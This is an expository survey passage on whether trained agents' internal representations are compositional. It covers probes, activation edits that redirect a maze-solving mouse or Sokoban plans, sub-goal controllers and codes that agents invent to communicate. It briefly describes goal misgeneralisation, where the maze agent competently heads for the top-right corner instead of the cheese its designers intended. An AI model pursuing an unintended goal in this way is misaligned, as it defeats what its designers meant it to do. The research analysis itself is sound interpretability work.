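The teacher's perfect score is less surprising than the student's score, because the teacher's input includes the goal's coordinates. Subedi and colleagues suggest that the student preserves what it needs for control without reconstructing the geometry. This is possible because the layers that choose the action can combine activations nonlinearly, which a linear probe can't do. Reading shape from code B would require the same kind of combination. An R² near 0 therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

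The agreement between teacher and student was also far from complete. If left and right turns are equally common, two unrelated steering systems would agree on direction half the time. The correlations between the wheel speeds were 0.56 and 0.60, so the student's activations accounted for only about a third of the variation. The student was also trained partly to match the teacher's actions, so some agreement is unsurprising.

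Conversely, a probe may find information that the system doesn't act on. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four large pretrained robot policies, which learn mainly from recorded demonstrations rather than from reward. The researchers placed several objects within the robot's reach and changed only the object named in the instruction. In simulation, the policies went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots.

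Linear probes on these two policies could nevertheless identify the newly named object almost perfectly from the activations for the instruction. As the raw-input control shows, the instruction itself contains the object's name, so the probe could fail only if the activations lost it. An internal representation, as defined here, must also play a part in later computation, and there was little sign that the name affected which object the robot picked up. The probe's score alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the policies represented their goal as the object named in the instruction.

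The policies made some use of language. On a set of tasks that differed mainly in their goals, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced one policy's success rate from 98.0% to 11.7%. Jiang, Cao and colleagues point out that robot datasets often pair a scene with only one task, so a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene. They found that further training on the robot tasks made the activations for the instruction depend more on the scene and less on the named object, but they don't claim that this change caused the failures. Testing that would require editing the activations and observing which object the robot reaches for. Researchers have done similar experiments with agents that push boxes or navigate mazes.

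## Changing activations and watching behaviour

An intervention tests whether an agent uses the information that a probe finds in its activations. The researcher gives the agent an ordinary observation, runs the network as far as a middle layer, changes some of the activations there, and runs the remaining layers to get the action probabilities. The observation is the same with and without the edit, so any difference in the action probabilities must come from the edit.

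### What a compositional code predicts

Interventions can also test whether a representation has reusable parts. Suppose an agent stores its goal in either code A or code B, the two codes for coloured cubes and balls described earlier, and the goal is the red cube, which is (1, 1) in both. The table shows what happens if a researcher subtracts 2 from the first unit, the second or both.

| Units edited | New activations | Goal in code A | Goal in code B |
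|---|---|---|---|
| First | (−1, 1) | blue cube | blue ball |
| Second | (1, −1) | red ball | red ball |
| Both | (−1, −1) | blue ball | blue cube |

In code A, the first edit changes only the colour, and it would also turn a red ball into a blue ball. In code B, the same edit also changes the shape. The edit that changes only the colour is (−2, −2) for a cube but (−2, 2) for a ball, so no single edit turns both objects blue while preserving their shapes.

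With a code like A, editing one part should therefore change only the behaviour that depends on that part. The same edit should work whatever the other parts are, and two edits together should have both effects.

The last prediction is the hardest to test, because probabilities don't add up. Suppose one edit raises the probability of a left turn from 0.5 to 0.8 and another raises it from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding both increases to 0.5 would give 1.2, which is impossible. The first edit multiplies the odds of a left turn by 4 and the second by 9, so independent effects would multiply them by 36, giving a probability of about 0.97. The edits also have to be fairly large. A network's output changes almost in proportion to a tiny edit, so the effects of two tiny edits will add up in nearly any network, however it is organised.

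### A mouse that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) edits the activations of an agent that moves a mouse through a maze. Another team had trained the agent by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and takes a small colour image of the maze as input.

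During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. After training, when the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

Mini and colleagues analysed about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and a statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese when it was far away. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how long the journey takes.

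About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze, so each activation corresponds to a location in the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese.

They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% of cases when it was in the same place. The second figure would be zero if the channels represented only the position of the cheese.

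A further test on 30 mazes measured the average change in action probabilities over all squares of each maze, with randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a clear difference only for the cheese channels. But those channels had about 70% of their effect even when the position matched. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker support than they expected. The channels seem to carry the position of the cheese along with other information about the maze.

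### Retargeting the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation, even when the real cheese was visible elsewhere.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and targeted each square of the maze in turn. They scored each attempt by the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target:

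score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are not the probability of arriving. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time.

Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

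The experiment supports the first of the three predictions. The edit changed where the mouse went but not its ability to find its way through the maze. Testing whether edits combine requires a second part to edit.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

In a 2023 post, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, described two edits that change all the activations in the layer at once. The first uses a "cheese vector". To calculate it, the researchers place the mouse at the start of a maze, record the activations with and without the cheese, and subtract:

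cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

Turner gives an example with only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

Subtracting this vector while the mouse is at the start gives (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), the activations without cheese, so the mouse ignoring the cheese would not be surprising. But the researchers subtract the same vector wherever the mouse goes. If the activations at another square are (0, 0), subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), which may not be what the network would produce there without the cheese.

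The "top-right vector" comes from a comparison between the original maze and a version in which the mouse can reach a square further up in the top-right corner:

top-right vector = activations with the higher square reachable − activations in the original maze

To continue the example, suppose the activations are (3, 2) in the altered maze and (1, 3) in the original. The top-right vector is then (2, −1). Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at a square with activations (0, 0) gives

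(0, 0) − (1, 1) + (2, −1) = (1, −2).

The activations add up because that is how the edit works. Whether the effects on behaviour also add up is an empirical question.

Each edit worked when applied alone. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork, and adding the top-right vector made it more likely to turn towards the corner. Surprisingly, adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector did not make it avoid the corner. Turner did not know why. He found one exception, a network trained on mazes with cheese in a six-by-six area. Adding the cheese vector increased that network's cheese-seeking in the one maze he mentions.

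The vectors also worked in other mazes, within limits. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. When Turner added a top-right vector from one maze in a second maze, the mouse went to the corner. In a third, it went up and then right but didn't quite reach the corner. Vectors from small mazes sometimes sent the mouse along strange paths in larger ones. The method for making a cheese vector worked in nearly all of the 14 other networks trained by the same team. The exceptions were one network that never went out of its way for cheese and another where the result was ambiguous.

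Turner describes the two vectors as having "roughly additive effects". When he applied both, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner, as the third prediction requires. The evidence is weak, because the paper shows the combination in only one maze, using pictures of the mouse's preferred direction at each square. The measurements over 100 mazes cover each vector separately. A proper test would measure the odds of each action in those mazes with neither vector, with each alone and with both, then compare the combined effect with the product of the separate effects. The two goals also conflict at the fork, so an edit that makes the cheese less attractive will tend to make the corner more attractive. A pair of edits that changed unrelated behaviours would be easier to interpret.

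### Perception or motivation

The edits Turner called "motivational vectors" may change what the network registers about the maze rather than which goal it pursues. A reader who replied to his post suggested this for the top-right vector. In the reader's deliberately simple model, the mouse values a destination at x + y, its distance from the left of the maze plus its distance from the bottom, with a bonus of 10 if it has cheese. If the best corner the mouse can reach is worth 38 and the cheese is on a square worth 30 before the bonus, the mouse goes to the cheese, which is worth 40 in total. If the top-right vector then makes the network register a path to a corner worth 48, the mouse will go there instead, although the value it places on cheese and corners hasn't changed.

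The evidence on the cheese vector mostly fits this reading. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, although in at least one maze it didn't. The two-square limit also fits, since a subtraction that hides cheese at one position should work only near that position. If the subtraction instead reduced a general desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is.

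The perceptual reading could also explain why the opposite edits have so little effect. The network already detects the cheese, so adding the cheese vector gives it no information. Subtracting the top-right vector would remove a path that the network hasn't detected. But this reading doesn't explain the exception in the six-by-six network.

Turner anticipated this kind of objection by defining "wants X" as steering towards X in certain contexts. By that definition, the top-right vector does make the mouse want the corner, but so would opening a real path to it. The dispute matters less for compositionality than it might seem, because the network could have separate parts for cheese and for open paths on either reading. The two readings differ on whether those parts belong to a representation of the maze or of the goal.

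### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that had learned the game from reward, without a model of the game to search through.

The agent's network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 activations in memory for every square of the eight-by-eight board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

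Bush and colleagues hypothesised that the agent plans using two concepts, each of which applies to one square at a time:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it won't do so again.
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

These values depend on what the agent does later, so the observation doesn't contain them. Linear probes predicted them far better from the activations than from the raw observation. A probe that read only the 32 activations at a square did almost as well as one that also read the neighbouring squares, so the network stores each square's part of the plan at that square's position.

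If each probe prediction is drawn as an arrow, the arrows often form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In some levels, the routes from two boxes first led to the same target, and one of them later changed to lead to a different target. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the probes' predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as the arrows appeared.

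To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for a direction to the first square of the long route. The edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

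| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were surprisingly effective, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent to the only alternative. Their success also varied widely between sets. The comparison is most convincing for boxes in layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever worked, and least convincing for boxes in layer 1.

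The same vector for "never" worked on different squares, as the second prediction requires, but much of this reuse comes from the network's design. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every square, so once training has produced a code for "push down" that works in one place, the network can use it everywhere else without having to learn to do so.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined another network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. They classified 59 of the 96 channels in its memory as path channels. For example, a channel for "box moves right" is active at each square from which a box will move right.

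Taufeeque and colleagues compared edits to these channels with edits based on probes, measuring how often each made the agent take a chosen alternative action. For box movements, editing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and editing along the probe's direction worked 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that the probes had given weight to some channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict accurately and still be a poor guide to which activations to edit.

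The network's weights also show how it builds a plan:

1. The layers that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend each path by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Separate weights allow a path to turn, and these are weaker, so the network prefers straight lines.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same weights that extend paths spread these back along a blocked path and erase it.
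4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the last step by changing the network's weights. In a level with two equally good routes, they removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, and both routes stayed active. They also strengthened the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 level. The researchers found the main components of this mechanism in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

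An agent can keep planning after it starts moving. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports probes on newer Sokoban agents with two or four layers. The four-layer agent had more complete plans at first, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves.

### Whether a plan made of arrows is compositional

These plans meet the basic definition of compositionality. Each part has a constant meaning, such as "push the box on this square to the right", and the parts and their arrangement determine the route. The network can also combine the parts in new ways. Bush and colleagues found connected routes in levels with five or six boxes, although the agent had trained only on levels with four. They found them even in levels from which they had removed the agent.

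The plans also have a simple form of role-filler binding. Squares are the roles and directions are the fillers, and the network binds them by storing each direction at the position for its square. The network therefore represents moving right from square A and down from square B differently from the same plan with the two directions swapped.

But this form of binding is limited, because a single arrow can't represent two boxes that need to pass through the same square in different directions. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network handles this with separate short-term and long-term channels. The later push is active in a long-term channel well in advance, and appears in the short-term channel once the earlier push is over. This amounts to two sets of roles, "next" and "later". Nothing in these studies suggests that the network can add roles as it needs them, the way a sentence can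 go on to describe a third and a fourth push.

The plans are therefore more like annotated maps than sentences. For example, they have no obvious counterpart to "if" or "or". Two competing routes can be active at once, but in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, later ticks resolve the conflict, so it isn't a lasting representation of a choice.

The Sokoban results also complicate the prediction that editing one part should leave the rest unchanged. When Bush and colleagues changed the arrows on a few squares, the network changed other arrows to make a connected route. A planner should do this, since changing one arrow alone would usually break the route. Redirecting two boxes that don't get in each other's way would be a better test of independence. If the parts of the plan are separate, each edit should change only one box's route, and both edits together should change both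 routes. Bush and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because both parts of their edit served the same detour.

### Controllers for sub-goals

A plan can also have parts that follow one another in time. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for such parts in networks that had learned to predict the next action in recordings of skilled behaviour. The tasks involved visiting coloured squares in a set order, either by moving around a seven-by-seven grid or by controlling the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings did not label the goals.

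The researchers first gave themselves the labels. They froze the network and trained a separate controller for each sub-goal, such as one colour for the robot or a fixed pair of colours in the grid. A controller edits the activations e in one layer as follows:

e becomes e + Ue

where U is a matrix of learned weights. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this edit depends on the current activations. For example, a matrix that adds the first activation to the second turns (2, 1) into (2, 3) but (−2, 1) into (−2, −1).

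Switching these controllers on in the right order solved new tasks with a high success rate. The new grid task had six sub-goals instead of the three in training, and none of its five transitions between sub-goals had occurred in training. This is good evidence that the controllers are reusable, because the same matrix for a sub-goal worked when different sub-goals came before and after it. However, each environment had only one new order of colours, although the positions of the colours and walls varied.

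In the same experiment, linear probes could read the sub-goal from the middle of the network to near its end, but the controllers worked best in the middle. By the later layers, the network may already have turned the sub-goal into particular movements.

### Finding and sequencing the controllers

Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the labels and trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find the sub-goals itself. At each step, it proposes a short code of eight numbers, which it can convert into a controller matrix. A switch β between 0 and 1 determines how much of the new proposal to use:

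new code = β × proposal + (1 − β) × old code

When β is 0, the old controller stays in place, and when β is 1, a new one replaces it. During this stage, the metacontroller receives the whole recording, including what happens later, and learns to produce controllers that help the frozen network predict the actions.

Training also penalises proposals that carry a lot of information. When the switch is off, the network ignores the proposal, which then incurs no penalty. The metacontroller can therefore keep the penalty low by making informative proposals only when the behaviour changes. It learned to do almost exactly this, with its switch staying near 0 for long periods and jumping to about 1 when the sub-goal changed, even though nobody had marked these moments.

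This depended on freezing the original network. When the researchers trained both networks together, the switch usually turned on only once, at the beginning. Apparently, training on action prediction had already organised the original network's activations by sub-goal, and the network lost that organisation when it was trained further with the metacontroller.

In the last stage, a new policy trained with reward replaced the part of the metacontroller that had access to future steps. The policy used the network's current activations to choose a code, and the resulting controller stayed on until the switch triggered a new choice. The only reward came from completing the whole sequence. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because random variation in single actions produced a complete sequence only about once in a million attempts. Choosing codes made the search much smaller. If each code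 reliably stood for one of the grid's four sub-goals, there would be only 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six. The new method reached a high success rate, while the alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes.

Success in this last stage is weaker evidence for reusable parts than success in the experiment with labels, because the policy can choose a slightly different code each time and so might use a different version of "go to blue" in each situation. Kobayashi and colleagues tested reuse by inserting codes from some runs of the robot into others. Inserting a code for one colour partway through a run raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%, and from 10% to 24% for a transition that never occurred in training. The codes do carry over to new situations, but most attempts still failed.

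These controllers combine only by running one after another. The metacontroller holds one code at a time, so the experiments don't show that any pattern of activations represents a whole sequence such as "blue, then red". They also don't test whether a part keeps its meaning when it changes roles within a single representation. Researchers have begun to study that question in language models by swapping roles.

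### Activations the network never produces

All these experiments face the objection that an edit may produce a pattern of activations that does not occur in ordinary use. Training affects how later layers respond to the patterns that do occur. After such an edit, the agent's behaviour would show how the network reacts to an unusual pattern rather than what the edited activations normally do.

Suppose an activation always stays between 0 and 1 in normal runs, and a later unit responds only when that activation exceeds 3. Setting the activation to 5 will trigger the unit and may change the agent's behaviour, but the activation never has this effect in a normal run. Mini and colleagues' value of +5.5 is open to this objection, because they chose it by trying a range of values in one maze and keeping what worked. Turner raised the same objection about his own vectors. He was surprised that he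 could sometimes add ten times the top-right vector and still get fairly reasonable behaviour, though in other cases a large multiple made the action probabilities nonsensical.

One remedy is to use activations that the network itself has produced, as Mini and colleagues did when they copied the cheese channels from another maze. Each copied value is then realistic, but its combination with the unchanged activations may not be. For example, the copied channels might indicate cheese where the other channels indicate a wall.

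Random edits of the same size, as in the Sokoban experiments, show how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network. They don't rule out the objection completely, since a meaningful vector could also push the activations outside their normal range, but in a direction that changes behaviour more.

Setting a channel to zero might produce an unusual pattern, so Taufeeque and colleagues instead erased only its memory from the previous step and let the network recalculate the channel from the current observation. The channel could then respond to the board but couldn't store a plan from one step to the next. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. When they matched the group sizes by using 37 randomly chosen path channels, the reduction was still 41.3%.

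Another check is to make the corresponding change in the environment and compare the results. If editing the activations has the same effect as moving or removing the cheese, the edit has probably changed what the researcher intended. This works well for objects in a maze but is harder for a plan, because the experimenter can't place a plan on the board.

Failed edits are difficult to interpret as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that navigates a grid. Probes could read information about the grid from its activations, but edits to a single layer did not easily steer the model. The model might not use the information, or it might have copies in other layers that the edit left intact, which is the explanation the paper favours. Changing every copy at once could show which explanation is right,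 but the more activations a researcher changes, the more likely they are to create a pattern that the network would never produce.

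## Codes that agents invent to communicate

Probes and edits require a researcher to find the relevant activations among thousands. Messages between agents are easier to study because each consists of a few easily recorded symbols. In the usual experiment, a speaker sees an object and sends symbols to a listener, which has to pick out the object from several others or reconstruct a description of it. The symbols have no meaning at first, but if both agents earn a reward when the listener succeeds, they can settle on meanings during training, forming an emergent code.

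When agents invent a code with one symbol for red and another for cube, their internal representations may seem to have the same two parts. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026), a survey of about ten years of this research, argues that a compositional code needs symbols for features of the environment, so agents that invent one must have separated those features in what they observe. The survey describes such agents as a "model organism" for studying how a neural network can come to represent the world as combinations of discrete concepts.

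But agents can send non-compositional messages even when their internal representations are compositional, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a speaker represents coloured cubes and balls with code A from earlier, in which one unit gives the colour and the other the shape. It could still learn an unrelated symbol for each of the four objects. A speaker with code B, whose second unit means different shapes for red and blue objects, could send "red" followed by "cube", because the layers that choose the symbols can work out the shape from both units together. The messages also depend on how many symbols are available, what the listener can learn and what earns a reward.

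### The size of the vocabulary

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, showed that the channel strongly affects the code agents invent. In their game, an answerer sees an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles (64 possible objects). A questioner can't see the object but has to report two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The agents talk for two rounds, each sending one symbol per round. Both earn 1 point if the questioner gets both attributes right and lose 10 if it doesn't.

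The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects, with three versions of the channel.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer remembers the first round | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | An arbitrary pair of symbols for each object |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | Answers whose meaning depends on the task and the round |
| 3 | 4 | No | One symbol for each value of the attribute in question |

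The agents achieved near-perfect scores in training with all three. But with 64 symbols, they reported the right attributes for only 25.6% of the objects they had not seen in training, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The answerer had mostly ignored the questions and sent an arbitrary name for each object, so the agents had no agreed names for new objects.

With twelve symbols, the answerer could have used one for each colour, shape and style, but it didn't. The questioner conveyed the whole task in its first symbol, so the answerer had 144 possible pairs of symbols to distinguish only 16 pairs of values. It could therefore give each pair of values its own pair of symbols, and the second symbol had no meaning apart from the first. This code still failed on unseen combinations of values.

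A compositional code appeared only when the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer then used "1" to mean blue when asked about colour, in either round. Bailey and colleagues report that these agents succeeded on most of the unseen combinations.

In all three versions, the answerer's network first coded the object's colour, shape and style separately, then joined the three codes end to end. Its first representation of the object therefore had separate parts even when its messages had none. Inferring the format of that representation from the messages would have given the wrong answer in two of the three versions.

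Later work supports the view that rewarding agents for successful communication is rarely enough to produce a compositional code. Bailey and colleagues conclude that agents also need a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings they must express. Periodically replacing the listener with an untrained one also helps, apparently because a code with reusable parts is easier for a new listener to learn. In a 2019 study by Li and Bowling, the benefit was greatest when all the listeners were replaced at once.

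Limiting the code too much can hurt generalisation. The survey compares Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), who rewarded agents for favouring a small set of symbols and got more compositional codes, with Luna and colleagues (2020), who penalised long messages as well and got worse generalisation. These measures change the channel or the listener, not how the speaker represents what it sees. If they change the code, the code can't be a simple copy of that representation.

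### What the listener understands

A listener may also fail to understand a compositional message by combining the meanings of its parts. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional understanding in signaling games*, gives the example of a professor who wears a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender reports the garment, another reports the colour, and a receiver has to name the outfit. In the standard model, the receiver keeps a separate set of tallies for each pair of words, with one tally per outfit. Each success adds to the tally for the outfit it chose, making it more likely to choose that outfit when it receives the same pair again.

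In Freeborn's simulation, once the agents have learned a code for describing a professor's outfit, one sender replaces "red" with "rouge", a word the receiver doesn't know. The receiver should still be able to work out from "rouge" and "dress" that the professor is wearing a dress. A message that identifies one of four outfits carries 2 bits of information, and the garment alone gives 1 bit. Half the messages now contain "rouge", so the average should fall from 2 bits to 1.5. It fell to about 1, because the receiver had learned "red dress" as a single unit and got nothing from any message that contained the new word.

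Freeborn solved the problem by changing only the receiver. One version of the receiver keeps a tally for each word. After "red" and "dress", its tallies favour the red dress over the red suit or the blue dress by only two to one, so it also needs a rule that turns a modest lead into a strong preference. Another version keeps tallies for both single words and pairs of words. It loses about half a bit if it assumes that an unfamiliar word has no bearing on the familiar one, and about a full bit if it treats the whole message as unfamiliar.

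The senders use the same code with all these receivers, so we can't tell from their messages which kind of receiver is listening. Topographic similarity can't distinguish the receivers either because, as Bailey and colleagues point out, it measures only how the sender uses the code.

An agent may be unable to interpret the messages it sends. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, trained pairs of agents to forage in a five-by-five grid. Each agent could see the score of only one of two items, and the agents had to pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment. At every step, each agent sent the other one of four symbols, and the pairs succeeded in more than 95% of episodes. When the researchers paired an agent with a copy of itself, it failed because it had learned to interpret only its partner's symbols.

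If agents simply sent messages in their internal format, one would expect an identical network to have less trouble understanding them. Training agents in larger groups, and sometimes with copies of themselves, encouraged codes that each agent could both send and understand.

### An argument against the language of thought

Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, uses an emergent code to argue against the idea that thought requires a language-like medium. The argument starts from a thought experiment in which two agents invent an efficient code that people can't interpret, then have to switch to a language-like code that people designed. Zhang reasons that if the agents' thinking were language-like, they should lose little performance in the switch. A large drop would suggest that they think in some other format.

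To test this, Zhang trained pairs of agents to meet at a treasure in a five-by-five grid. The agents start at fixed corners and succeed when both are on the treasure's square. They gain 10 points for success and lose 1 for each step. Each agent sees its own position and the treasure's but not its partner's. At every step, it receives one of four symbols from its partner.

In one condition, the agents learned which symbols to send, while in the other they followed a fixed rule based on which quadrant the treasure was in, as seen from the sender. Over the last 100 of 500 training episodes, agents with the emergent code took 28.7 steps on average and agents with the fixed code took 43.2.

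The main problem is that the task doesn't require communication. An agent that knows its own position and the treasure's can walk to the treasure and wait there. No square is more than 8 moves from a corner, and two agents doing this would need between 5 and 6 steps on average. Zhang counted steps while the agents still moved randomly 10% of the time, but that should add only a step or two.

Agents using the emergent code and agents using the fixed code were both far slower than agents that ignored every message would have been. The experiment had no group without messages, so it shows which group was further from mastering a simple task, but not whether either code helped. The symbols may even have distracted the agents. Two symbols made up 77% of the emergent code, whereas the fixed code used all four about equally, so agents with the fixed code may have had more irrelevant variation to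 learn to ignore.

The fixed code is also a poor stand-in for a language. Its four symbols have no parts and no syntax, so it is neither compositional nor language-like in the sense of the six properties described earlier. The emergent code also consists of four single symbols. Zhang acknowledges that the fixed code is simplistic and predicts that the gap would persist or grow with a richer, compositional one. But the argument depends on that prediction, which the experiment doesn't test.

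Zhang attributes the slower performance to a "translation cost" that arises when agents have to force their internal states into an alien format. But the agents with the fixed code did no translating, because the rule computed their messages directly from their positions. They only had to learn what to do with the symbols they received.

The experiment also differs from the thought experiment because Zhang trained separate agents under each code instead of making the same agents switch codes. The results of a switch would be hard to interpret, since agents might do worse only because the new code was unfamiliar. The foraging agents, for example, failed when they had to interpret their own symbols instead of their partner's, although both sets of symbols had emerged in training.

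Some of the reported figures can't be right as they stand. Zhang gives the emergent code an entropy of 2.6 bits and the fixed code 1.8, and concludes from this that the emergent code is more complex. But four symbols can have an entropy of at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the 2.6 figure is impossible unless Zhang calculated it over something else, such as sequences of symbols. If two symbols make up 77% of the emergent code's messages, its entropy is at most about 1.78 bits, while even use of all four symbols gives 2. By this measure, the fixed code is more varied. Zhang also states in the conclusion that the emergent code took 50.5% fewer steps than the fixed code. It actually took 33.6% fewer, which means the fixed code took 50.5% more.

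Zhang's replies to philosophical objections mostly concern whether the symbols mean anything. Wittgenstein argued that a language only one individual could understand would have no standard of correct use. Zhang answers that the two agents provide that standard for each other, because misunderstandings reduce their reward. John Searle argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and Zhang answers that emergent symbols get their significance from their role in successful cooperation. Both answers could be correct however the agents' internal representations are structured.

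Zhang claims that the agents coordinate without any internal syntax, but didn't examine their activations. The closest evidence comes from a classifier that identified an agent's situation from its symbols with 58% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance and 100% for the fixed code. This suggests that the emergent symbols don't match the experimenter's categories very well, but it can't show whether the internal states that produced the symbols have parts.

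### Sending a rule to someone who has not seen the examples

Researchers can learn about format from a code only if the speaker has something complex to express and the listener has no other way of finding it out. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) describes a game that meets these conditions. The speaker sees two to four examples of a rule that transforms grids of coloured cells, then sends eight symbols, chosen from a set of 32, to an executor. The executor has not seen the examples and has to apply the rule to a new grid. Each rule is a sequence of one to three operations drawn from thirty basic ones, such as rotating the grid, swapping two colours or letting the coloured cells fall to one side.

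Capone compared two ways of training the speaker. Under reward training, the speaker tried four messages in each episode, and those that led to better results became more probable. Under gradient training, the executor's errors passed back through the symbols and indicated how the speaker should change each one. A third version of the game, used as a reference, replaced the symbols with lists of real numbers. The executor always learned from the correct answers, so reward shaped only the speaker.

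Capone withheld 212 pairs and 300 triples of operations from training, then checked whether they were new, since different sequences can produce the same transformation. For example, a quarter turn followed by a half turn is a three-quarter turn, and swapping two colours before rotating a grid has the same effect as swapping them afterwards. Capone had also rotated, reflected and recoloured the training episodes for variety, so an agent that learned to make cells fall left had also practised making them fall down.

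After allowing for all this, only 6 of the 212 pairs were new, and all six occurred as consecutive steps in triples the agents had trained on. A high score on the withheld pairs would mostly have measured how well the agents performed familiar transformations, so Capone tested composition on the 100 of the 300 triples that were new.

| Channel | New triples solved |
|---|---|
| Symbols, speaker trained by gradient | 19.1% |
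| Symbols, speaker trained by reward | 15.8% |
| Real numbers | 19.2% |

These scores are low, but the executor had to get every cell right, and copying the original grid would score zero. Other tests confirm that the symbols convey the rule. When Capone gave the executor a message from a different episode, it solved only about 1% of withheld pairs. A new executor trained on messages from the frozen, reward-trained speaker solved 11 to 12% of the new triples, compared with 0.4% with shuffled messages.

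The speaker's ability to recognise rules came from earlier training, however, not from reward. Capone first trained the part of the speaker that processes the examples to recognise when two sets of examples follow the same rule, then froze it. A simple comparison of its outputs could then identify the rule in 93% of cases, against 3% by chance. When the speaker instead learned to process the examples while learning to communicate, scores on new triples fell to 7.7% under gradient training and 1.7% under reward.

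### Composition without visible parts

If the code were built like a sentence, the message for "rotate, then swap colours" should contain the message for "rotate" or something close to it. To test this, Capone treated the most frequent message for each single operation as that operation's name. The message for a pair contained the name of one of its operations in 4% of cases under reward training and 2% under gradient training, compared with about 1% by chance. Topographic similarity was low for both codes, and positional disentanglement was near zero. The agents could carry out new combinations of operations, but their messages didn't visibly combine names for those operations.

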